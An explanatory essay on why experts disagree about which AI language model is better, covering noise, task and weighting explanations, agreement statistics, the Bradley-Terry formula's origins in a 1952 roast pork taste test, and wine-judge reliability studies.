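# What lasting expert disagreement about AI models reveals about their capability

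## Three explanations of expert disagreement and how to tell them apart

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers and outside researchers compare them mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and human evaluations, in which people see answers from two models and choose the better one. Developers also train models toward the answers that people favour. Both comparison and training are simplest when people who know the models well eventually agree about which one is better, but often they do not. Food and wine researchers have studied the same problem among professional tasters for decades.

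The models released in November 2026 are a good example. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested them for the research firm SemiAnalysis on 206 hard professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came sixth with 10.1%. Meanwhile, Twitter users were panning Astra and praising Neon, which some called the best model in the world.

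A day later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems yet has trouble working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback on the model was negative, though some people liked it. Broad capability indexes scored it almost the same as Fable. The two models top the index run by the research group Epoch AI, where Hong (2026) tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard for an employee. The argument began before these releases. In September, Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, described liking Anthropic's models but still rated OpenAI's previous Astra a level above them.

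### Noise, tasks and weightings

One possible explanation is noise. A rater is anyone who judges items, such as a taster, an exam grader, or a user who votes between two answers. Raters get tired, hurry, or have no real opinion, and on another day they would choose differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found examples in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In the most extreme case, one person rated the same exchange, a hello and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

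Experts may also disagree about which model is best because they use models for different work, even when they would judge each task the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes using Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most things, considers it better than Fable 5.2 at editing, and uses Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Someone who only edits and someone who only works on hard engineering problems could agree with all of this and still prefer different models.

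The remaining explanation is that the models differ in several attributes, and raters weight those attributes differently. An attribute is one describable property of an item, such as the bitterness of a coffee or the accuracy of an answer. A rater's weighting is how much each attribute counts in their overall judgment. If Astra is strong on hard problems but weak at grasping what people mean, two raters can agree about both and still prefer different models.

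Kan and colleagues combine two of these explanations. They argue that most people who post opinions do not work on problems hard enough to strain the best models, so their verdicts reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. That may well be right, but social media posts cannot settle it, because scattered opinions look the same whichever explanation is true. Telling the explanations apart requires judgments collected for that purpose.

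### Repeatability and agreement

Repeatability is how often a rater gives the same judgment when unknowingly shown the same item again. Agreement is how often different raters give an item the same judgment. The two are easy to confuse, and most studies of AI models report only agreement.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike different models' answers are, shows how to measure repeatability. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two answers in reverse order. The delay made it harder to repeat a rating from memory, and the reversal helped show whether the order affected their rating. In 24 such repeats, the annotators gave the same overall rating 16 times and never moved by more than one point.

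Raw agreement is hard to interpret by itself because raters agree partly by luck. Two people who toss fair coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa, for more, correct for this. They take the agreement above the level expected by chance and divide it by the most that raters could have achieved above that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

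Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. It can handle missing ratings and scales with many steps. When seven readers compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), two readers agreed 53.9% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.07.

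The correction for chance agreement can be large when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same label to 89% of benchmark questions, yet kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply chance agreement of about 85%, as expected if about 92% of all labels were the same. In *I play of the cello* (2026), annotators compared natural and less natural phrasings in several languages, and kappa for one Japanese set was exactly 0 despite high raw agreement. The first annotator had picked sentences for which the natural phrasing would always win, which left no variation to agree on. Raters who hardly disagree can therefore have a kappa near zero, so a low kappa should be read alongside the raw agreement.

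### A model that wins 60% of the votes

In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two items is better, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Public leaderboards usually combine these judgments into one strength score per model, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, very different groups of raters could have produced that result.

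Suppose first that each judgment is an independent random choice, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Two raters both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. For the same reason, a rater who sees the pair again repeats their earlier judgment 52% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies if we replace the coins with people whose tastes are fixed, 60% of whom always choose A and 40% of whom always choose B. Two people picked at random still agree 52% of the time, but each person makes the same choice when asked again.

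Finally, suppose model A is better on 60% of tasks and model B is better on the rest, and every rater correctly identifies the better model for their task. Two raters with different tasks will favour the same model 52% of the time, but they will always agree if they have the same task.

| What lies behind the 60% | Agreement, each rater with their own task | Agreement on a shared task | Repeatability |
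|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: every rater is a 60/40 coin | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Different weightings: fixed tastes, split 60/40 | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| Different tasks: A is better on 60% of them | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Having experts judge answers to the same task separates the task explanation from the other two, and having each expert judge the same answers again separates noise from fixed taste. Collecting more ordinary votes can't do either, because for any single pair of answers, the win rate already determines how often two random raters will agree. A thousand extra voters would measure the 60% more precisely without revealing its cause.

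Kappa can't distinguish the coins from the people of fixed taste either. Chance agreement over the pooled votes is 52%, which makes kappa zero for both groups. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, lists unclear instructions, poor training and real subjectivity among the possible causes of low agreement. A project manager who replaces raters because of a low kappa may be removing people with firm preferences.

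*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result. An analyst can recover the average preference from anonymous forced-choice votes, but can learn nothing about how much of the disagreement is lasting. With repeated votes by the same people, the analyst can measure lasting disagreement by taking the rate at which different raters disagree and subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves. For the coins, this is 48% − 48% = 0. For the people of fixed taste, it is 48% − 0% = 48 percentage points, the largest gap that a 60% win rate allows.

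Their analysis also covers people who have no preference but must choose because the form requires it. Suppose that 20% of raters firmly prefer A and the other 80% are indifferent and toss a fair coin. A gets the 20% plus half of the 80%, for a total of 60% again. Two raters agree 52% of the time, as before, and repeatability is 60%. Other mixtures of firm and wavering raters would give the same repeatability, so repeating the question is not enough on its own to identify the indifferent raters. Letting people answer "no preference" would identify them.

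Real data will usually mix all of this. Say that two raters with separate tasks favour the same model 52% of the time, two raters on a shared task agree 65% of the time, and one rater who sees the shared task twice repeats the judgment 80% of the time. Sharing the task then accounts for 13 points of agreement and being the same person for another 15. The last 20 points are inconsistency within raters. (Statisticians can also correct the agreement between raters for that inconsistency.)

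Few datasets contain the necessary judgments. Arena is a website where the public votes between two models' answers. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out that its January 2024 data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Users averaged fewer than three votes each, too few to learn much about any one person. Aiyer and Shao also note that a user may want a brief answer for one task and a detailed one for another. A proper repeat therefore needs the same person to judge the same task again.

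The difficulty with shared tasks is that many people must judge the same item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated evaluations using real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. Researchers commonly collect one to five ratings per item, but Korn and Welty found that capturing the spread of opinion often takes more than ten, partly because raters can be split quite differently on items with the same majority label.

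### What a stable split implies about the models

Suppose that the measurements are in and the split turns out to be stable. The same raters, on the same tasks, keep choosing different models. What follows about the models themselves? A simple model of judgment gives an answer. Let a rater's overall score for an item be a weighted sum of its attributes:

overall score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + weight₂ × attribute₂ + …

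The difference between A's score and B's score is then

weight₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + weight₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

where A₁ is A's level on the first attribute, B₁ is B's, and so on. If A is at least as good as B on every attribute, none of the brackets is negative. If no weight is negative either, the whole sum cannot be negative, whatever the weights are. A then dominates B. Raters may differ as much as they like about the importance of accuracy or clarity, and still none of them has a reason to prefer B. Some will vote for B by mistake, but they will not do so reliably.

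If some raters consistently prefer model A and others consistently prefer model B on the same tasks, each model must be better than the other at something.

Two invented profiles illustrate both situations. Rater P weights accuracy at 80% and clarity at 20%, and rater Q does the reverse.

| Profile | Model | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall score, rater P | Overall score, rater Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
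| Dominance | A | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Dominance | B | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Trade-off | A | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Trade-off | B | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

P and Q both choose A under the dominance profile, as would anyone else with non-negative weights. Under the trade-off profile, P chooses A and Q chooses B. The choice switches at a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, where both models score 7.4. If 60% of raters put more weight than that on accuracy and 40% put less, A wins 60% of the votes and each rater makes the same choice every time. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of fixed tastes, but here the raters' different weights explain their tastes.

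The argument works for any way of combining attributes, not just a weighted sum, as long as more of an attribute never lowers the overall score. It also requires a complete list of what raters care about. When people compare whole products instead of anonymous answers, that list includes price and speed, so a stable preference for B may mean only that B is cheaper.

A stable split shows that neither model dominates, but raters can also be unanimous when neither does. If every rater had put 80% of the weight on accuracy, A would have won every vote in the trade-off profile even though B was the clearer writer. A stable split also doesn't show how large the differences are. A could be far ahead on nine attributes and slightly behind on a tenth that a few raters value highly.

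A model can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time, so a disagreement between experts over one pair of answers isn't enough to compare the models. It is evidence about the models when the same trade-off keeps appearing across many tasks and newly generated answers.

In the task explanation, similarly, a person's verdict on a model is roughly its quality on each kind of task, weighted by how often that person does it. If model A is better at engineering and model B at editing, neither is better at every task, even though raters given the same task agree. This kind of disagreement can therefore also reflect real differences in ability, which separate scores for each kind of task would reveal. There may be few separate abilities, though, since one statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores.

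### Style, perception and misleading cues

The assumption that no weight is negative fails for some of the attributes people notice most, such as length. Other things being equal, nobody wants a less accurate answer, but plenty of people want a shorter one. If two models gave equally accurate and equally clear answers, one in 150 words and the other in 600, readers would disagree about which was better year after year, even though neither model was better at anything.

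In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this division in PRISM, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. They searched the written feedback for explicit requests and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the search missed most of the indirect requests. Longer answers earned higher ratings on average, but people who had asked for brevity in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. People also differed in how much weight they gave to length, and these differences were stable.

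It therefore helps to separate ability from style. Models differ in ability when one has more of an attribute that practically everyone wants more of, and in style when the attribute is one that some people want more of and others want less of, such as length or warmth. Economists similarly distinguish vertical differences among products, which all buyers would rank the same way, from horizontal differences, which buyers rank according to taste. The dominance argument supports a conclusion about ability only after someone has ruled out style as the source of the disagreement.

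It can be hard to tell whether an attribute such as wordiness reflects a model's default style or its ability. One check is to ask the wordier model for a short answer. If it writes a good one, the difference was in default style, but if it cannot be brief without dropping something important, it lacks an ability that the other model has.

The disagreement over Astra depends partly on this distinction. Mowshowitz complains that Astra fails to understand what the user wants, which is a shortfall in ability, since no one wants to be misunderstood. Kan and colleagues use the word "unpleasantness", which could mean the same failing or a manner that some people mind and others do not. If it means the manner, the critics may have found only something they dislike, rather than something that other models do better.

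The argument also assumes that all raters perceive the same attributes, and they may not. A lawyer can spot an invented precedent that a layperson takes for solid research, so the two can reach opposite verdicts even if they give accuracy equal weight. Raters may also define the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. A repeatability test will not catch this problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently.

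Irrelevant cues are even worse because they can make raters consistently prefer the inferior answer. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as somewhat more factual and informative. The link was weak, and longer answers may contain more facts. But a rater who treats length as a sign of accuracy and never checks the facts will choose the longer answer every time, even when the added sentences are wrong, and will seem reliable. To detect the mistake, someone has to check the facts in both answers and compare the results with the votes.

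## The roast pork test of 1952 and the formula behind model leaderboards

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into one strength score per model, comes from food research. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it around 1950 at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station in Blacksburg, where a federal agency was funding better statistics for taste tests. Their 1952 paper used as one example a small test in which two people tasted roast pork. The two tasters disagreed, but their combined votes no longer showed the disagreement.

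Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, explains why comparing pairs suits tasters better than scoring each sample. Some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale, while others stay in one part of it. Scores also depend on which other samples are served. Bradley quotes two food researchers who called a numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples' scores shrank when they served a better third sample. Tasters also tire quickly, and someone who only has to pick the better of two samples needs no scale and has little to remember.

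### One strength per item

The formula gives each item a single positive number, its strength w:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

An item with strength 0.4 beats an item with strength 0.2 in 67% of comparisons (0.4/(0.4 + 0.2)). Only the ratios between strengths affect these percentages, so Bradley and Terry scaled the strengths to add up to 1.

With two items, the formula requires no assumptions, because the strengths are just the two win rates. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later handbook chapter, Bradley (1982) calls the step to three or more items a heuristic extension of that case. This step requires the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then under the formula A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C.

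The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the same formula in the late 1920s while rating chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts.

The Bradley-Terry formula also has a psychological interpretation. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the sensation an item produces varies slightly around a fixed average, and that people comparing two items report whichever sensation is stronger at that moment. He assumed that this variation followed the normal bell curve. Bradley showed in the 1953 article that a bell curve of almost the same shape gives the formula exactly. In this interpretation, if all raters share the same averages, any disagreement between them is momentary noise. Aiyer and Shao similarly argue that in AI evaluation, fitting a single Bradley-Terry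 model treats differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking.

### From votes to strengths

Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, which takes several rounds of calculation. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Every product starts with a strength of 0.25. Each round then replaces the strengths with

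new wᵢ = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ))

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times that tasters compared i with j. Product 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons, so its first new value is 205 / (261 / 0.5) = 0.39. Rescaling the four values to add up to 1 makes it 0.41, and the next round starts from there. After about ten rounds the strengths settle at 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14.

Nobody compared products 3 and 4 with each other. The strengths still imply that product 3 would win 62% of the time, because both had been compared with products 1 and 2. This makes the formula practical for leaderboards, where most pairs have few votes or none. Arena's public log up to August 2024 covers 129 models, which make 8,256 possible pairs. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2,650 of these pairs had at least 50 votes, not counting ties.

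The calculation has a definite answer only if every item is connected to every other by both a chain of wins and a chain of losses. *CoArena* (2026) credits this condition to the mathematician L. R. Ford. If one item never loses, the condition fails, and that item's strength goes to 1 while all the others go to 0, however much they differ among themselves.

Leaderboards usually show the logarithm of each model's strength, so that a fixed gap in points always means the same odds. On the common Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*). Arena uses the formula for chatbots, *SciArena* (2025) uses it for answers based on scientific literature, and *CoArena* uses it for agents that operate computers. Most reward models, which learn from human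 preferences to score answers during training, also use it.

### Two judges and three diets

The pork came from hogs on three diets, which Bradley's chapter identifies only by number. According to *Pork Tasting Data* (2025), the documentation for a software copy of the results, the diets were corn, corn with a peanut supplement, and corn with a large peanut supplement. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet was in ten comparisons per judge.

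| | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled: wins | Pooled: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 7 of 10 | 0.53 | 8 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Diet 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 | 12 of 20 | 0.43 |
| Diet 3 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 3 of 10 | 0.17 | 10 of 20 | 0.33 |

Bradley tests whether the pooled votes show any difference between the diets by comparing the probability of the votes under the fitted strengths with their probability if every choice were a coin toss. The result is a chi-square of 1.07 with 2 degrees of freedom, because the three strengths must add up to 1 and so only two can vary freely. Coin tosses would produce a value at least that large about 58% of the time. An analyst with only the pooled column would see no sign that diet affected the meat.

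To test whether the judges share one set of strengths, Bradley fits each judge separately. The negative logarithm of the votes' probability measures how badly a set of strengths fits. It is 6.72 for judge 1, 9.29 for judge 2 and 20.26 when both have to share the pooled strengths. The test statistic is twice the cost of sharing:

2 × (20.26 − 6.72 − 9.29) = 8.50

Fitting the judges separately adds two free strengths, so this chi-square also has 2 degrees of freedom. If the judges shared one set of strengths, a value this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time. (The scanned chapter prints the value as 8.30, but its other figures, including the total of 9.58 for the two tests, require 8.50.) Bradley attributes the large total to the judges' disagreement. Judge 1 almost never chose diet 1, while judge 2 chose it more often than any other diet, so their combined record for it was an unremarkable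 8 wins out of 20.

Thirty comparisons are very few, and chi-square probabilities are only approximate in small samples. If judge 1 had chosen diet 1 twice instead of once, the statistic would have fallen to between 5.4 and 6.0, and the probability would have risen above 5%. Coin tosses would produce votes at least as uneven as judge 1's about 2.5% of the time (chi-square 7.4), and votes at least as uneven as judge 2's about 33% of the time (chi-square 2.2). The evidence that the judges differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that judge 2 had any preference.

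The five repetitions also allow an estimate of how often a judge would repeat a choice. For diets 1 and 2, the fitted strengths imply that a judge would repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time on average, while the two judges would agree only 39% of the time. The 29-point gap is an estimate of their lasting disagreement.

More tasting by the same two judges would have made the pooled result more misleading. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the pooled chi-square would exceed 100. The ranking of diet 2, then 3, then 1 would be beyond statistical doubt, even though it would still put judge 2's favourite last.

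The 1953 article says that members of a small research panel, who look for differences between products, must be able to repeat their own judgments but need not always agree with one another. Bradley and Terry's method allows for such disagreement by fitting each judge separately and adding up the evidence that the diets differ.

### Testing whether one scale fits

Bradley's other check is whether any single set of strengths can describe the votes. In the four-product test, tasters compared five of the six possible pairs. Giving each of those five pairs its own win rate would match the votes perfectly. The formula has only three free strengths, and the check measures how much worse it fits the votes than the five separate rates do.

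| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first product | Wins implied by the strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

The chi-square is 2.02 with 5 − 3 = 2 degrees of freedom. A correct formula would fit the data at least this badly about 36% of the time, so Bradley had no reason to doubt it here.

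Bradley had fitted the formula to many food and consumer tests, and it usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed choices in pairs that included them. For example, if three soups are plain and one has chilli, people might choose between the plain soups by seasoning, so the best seasoned wins easily. Against the chilli soup, they might choose by whether they like chilli, so all three plain soups do about equally well. The formula cannot match both results with a single strength for the best plain soup.

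Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. Models from one family share most of their characteristics, so a vote between them depends on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often than its score implies. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for family membership barely changed the leaderboard, and no model moved more than three places.

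*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports a broader test, which rejected every possible single-score scale for Arena votes. The evidence was weaker when the analysis counted ties as half wins. Such a result also doesn't show that individual voters are inconsistent. If three people rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each person is consistent, yet the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

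A good fit, however, is not evidence that raters agree. If the two pork judges had voted equally often and exactly as each judge's own set of strengths implies, the pooled win rates for the three pairs would have been 37.0%, 43.0% and 57.0%. The best single scale gives 36.7%, 43.2% and 56.7%. Detecting differences that small would take tens of thousands of comparisons per pair, so in practice only the test for disagreement would reveal the judges' opposed tastes.

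Asking raters about each attribute separately may not solve the problem, because their answers may not be independent. Bradley's chapter includes a test of three brands of chocolate pudding in which tasters chose the better taste, colour and texture in each pair. In 45 of 62 comparisons, one pudding won on all three. Differences between the brands can't explain this, since in every pairing each brand won on all three nearly as often as the other. The tasters' overall impressions may have influenced their answers about each attribute.

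### What the tests require

The test of fit requires the number of wins for every pair. The test for disagreement also requires a record of who cast each vote, and enough votes from each person to estimate a separate set of strengths. Fifteen votes per person were just about enough for three diets. With 50 models, one person would have to cast at least 50 votes just to link them all by wins and losses, and far more for a useful estimate, but few Arena users cast anywhere near that many.

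Margins of error are also unreliable when the data don't record who cast each vote. In a 1958 test, 30 secretaries each compared every pair of five typewriter ribbons. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, points out that votes from the same secretary may depend on each other, while the usual calculation treats every vote as independent. Agresti could not check this because each secretary's individual ratings were not available.

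Only some of Arena's public data include a voter identifier. The log up to August 2024 has one based on the voter's network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to follow 24,508 voters for at least a month each. The identifier is imperfect because several people can share an address. A 2025 release of about 140,000 votes has no voter identity, as Moondra and colleagues note, but it does record the language of each conversation, so they could fit separate rankings by language. Bradley's test works the same way for groups as for individuals, but it then finds only disagreement between groups, not within them.

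Getting enough votes from each rater is easier when the raters are LLM judges, since one model can judge thousands of pairs. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) separates a consensus ranking from the ways each judge differs from it, much as Bradley and Terry did in the roast pork test. Its results cannot show whether human voters differ from the consensus in the same ways.

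Published model rankings do not routinely include either test. The paper that introduced Arena's ranking gave confidence intervals for the scores, but Bakshi and colleagues observe that it assumed one score per model without testing that assumption. Confidence intervals show how precisely the votes determine a score, but they do not show whether the voters agree.

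## Wine competitions: how much disagreement is noise

We can use the roast pork data to separate judges' wavering from their lasting tastes, but there are only 15 comparisons per judge. Wine competitions can supply far more evidence, because dozens of professionals score hundreds of wines without seeing the labels, and an organiser can easily serve the same wine twice.

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owns a small winery in California. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, Hodgson wondered how wines like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him test the judges.

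### Three glasses from one bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a series of 30 wines, three of which were poured from the same bottle without the judges' knowledge. Any difference between a judge's scores for those three had to come from the judge or from the circumstances of the tasting.

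About 10% of the judges kept their repeat scores within one medal group, while another 10% occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. In *Is Wine Fake?*, Alexander (2022) puts the average gap between two scores for the same wine at about four points, on a scale where most wines receive 80 to 100. At the State Fair, that was the difference between a low silver and a high silver. The same gap matters more where the medal thresholds are closer together. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets bronze, silver and gold at 80, 85 and 90 points, so a four-point rise moves four out of five silver scores up to gold.

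Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel. This splits the variation in scores into a part that follows the wine, a part that follows the judge, and a remainder. The hidden repeats show how much scores vary when the same judge scores the same wine again, and other differences count only if they are clearly larger than that. In about half of the panels, the awards depended only on the quality of the wine. In the rest, something else had a detectable effect, such as which judge was scoring. That effect could be as harmless as one judge marking every wine three points low, which doesn't change the order of the wines. With only four judges per panel, the analysis could also miss real differences in taste, so judges may still have disagreed in the panels where it found no such effect.

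Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. One likely reason is that every judge heavily penalises a serious fault, such as a smell of vinegar, while good wines differ in many smaller ways. Grouping scores by medal also exaggerates the contrast, because "no award" covers a wide range of scores. A judge can give a poor wine 68 the first time and 77 the second, and both scores mean no award.

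In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson later proposed that an expert should reach a weighted Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7 on repeat tastings. Unlike ordinary kappa, which treats every mismatch alike, the weighted version counts silver against gold as a smaller disagreement than bronze against gold. Fewer than 30% of the judges met this standard, both at the State Fair and in a large Australian study. A lower threshold would pass more judges, but *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) tried a range of definitions of "similar" scores, calculated how often a judge would pass each test by luck, and still found that few judges passed. Many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

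### Gold at one competition, nothing at the next

Hodgson then compared the results of more than 4,000 wines across 13 American competitions in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009). Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, and 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* (2009) that one organiser called the findings "hogwash".

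The 84% is weaker evidence of noise than it seems, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to go without an award. If a gold medallist had a 40% chance of no award at each of four other competitions, 87% of such wines would go without one at least once. Hodgson's stronger evidence is the distribution of gold medals across wines, which was what one would expect if a wine's gold at one competition had no bearing on its chance of gold at another. A lottery that gave every wine a 12% chance of gold at each of five competitions would also leave 47% of wines with at least one gold.

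This pattern can arise even if each judge is perfectly consistent, just as people with fixed tastes can produce the same win rate as coin tosses. If half the panels prefer ripe, powerful wines and half prefer light, fresh ones, a wine's medals depend on which panels taste it. The hidden pours at the State Fair are therefore more informative.

Competitions also differ in strictness. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared five of the largest international competitions and found that the share of entries that won a medal ranged from 30% to 83%. A score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards in Britain. Differences in strictness can explain why a wine wins gold at one competition and silver at another, but not why results would be unrelated, because a strict competition and a lenient one that agreed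 about quality would still favour the same wines.

### More tests with hidden repeats

The Australian study is Gawel and Godden's *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (2008). Over 15 years, they collected scores from 571 participants in an advanced tasting course, three-quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew the course was testing their consistency but not which wines were duplicates. They scored overall quality out of 20 and could weigh the aspects of a wine however they liked.

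Gawel and Godden measured repeatability in several ways, because a taster can do well on one measure and badly on another. Someone who scores every wine two points higher the second time keeps the wines in the same order but repeats none of the scores. Judged by order, two-thirds of tasters were significantly reliable with red wines and only half with whites. This is a modest standard, which requires only that a taster's two sets of scores be more closely related than chance would explain. Most tasters also gave the same wine similar scores both times while using a wide range of scores for different wines, so their consistency didn't come from scoring every wine alike.

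Tasters may have been more consistent with reds because of colour. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters used a deep colour as a cue to quality, which would be easy to repeat because the colour looks the same each time. The cue is sensible, since deeper reds tend to have more flavour, but some of the tasters' consistency may have come from seeing the wine rather than tasting it.

Two studies by Jeffrey Bodington, a consultant who analyses wine ratings, give a better idea of how far judges are from guessing. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examined four tastings in which judges were served the same wine more than once without being told. About a third of judges rated the repeats within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds within two ranks, which is closer than chance would usually produce. The result depended partly on the other wines in the tasting.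 A sweet wine among dry ones stands out, so a judge can easily rate it the same way twice.

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) used correlations to compare 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines between them. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relationship. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with those of other judges, but about 10% of judges were indistinguishable from people assigning scores at random. Some of those judges may not have been guessing, since a judge with consistent but unusual taste would also match nobody else.

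### How much the judges would differ without noise

Robert Ashton's 2012 paper *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* reviewed earlier research and found that judges agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with each other. The average correlation was about 0.50 between a judge's own repeat scores and about 0.34 between different judges' scores.

The second figure understates how similar the judges' underlying opinions are. Suppose that two judges have exactly the same taste, but that each adds some random error to every score. Their scores will not match perfectly, and the more error they add, the lower the correlation will be. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904:

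correlation without noise = correlation between judges / √(repeatability of judge 1 × repeatability of judge 2)

Here repeatability means the correlation between a judge's scores for the same wines on two occasions. The square root is the geometric mean of the two repeatabilities, and the formula follows from treating each score as a stable opinion plus an error. The errors make every judge's scores more spread out but, being random, add nothing to what two judges have in common. Dividing by the geometric mean removes the extra spread. With Ashton's averages, the calculation is

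0.34 / √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68

If each judge tasted every wine enough times for the errors to average out, the correlation between judges would double, from 0.34 to 0.68. The judges would still differ, because the correlation would be well below 1.

The same averages can be used to divide the variation in a typical judge's scores into three parts. About 34% reflects opinions that other judges share, another 16% (0.50 − 0.34) reflects stable opinions particular to that judge, and the remaining 50% is noise. Noise therefore makes up about three-quarters of the 66% that judges do not share, and lasting taste makes up about one-quarter.

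Noise seems to matter less when judges only have to say which of two wines is better. If scores follow a bell curve, two sets of scores with correlation r put a random pair of wines in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with arcsin in radians.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same order for a pair of wines |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one tasting each | 0.34 | 61% |
| One judge, two tastings | 0.50 | 67% |
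| Two judges, with noise removed | 0.68 | 74% |

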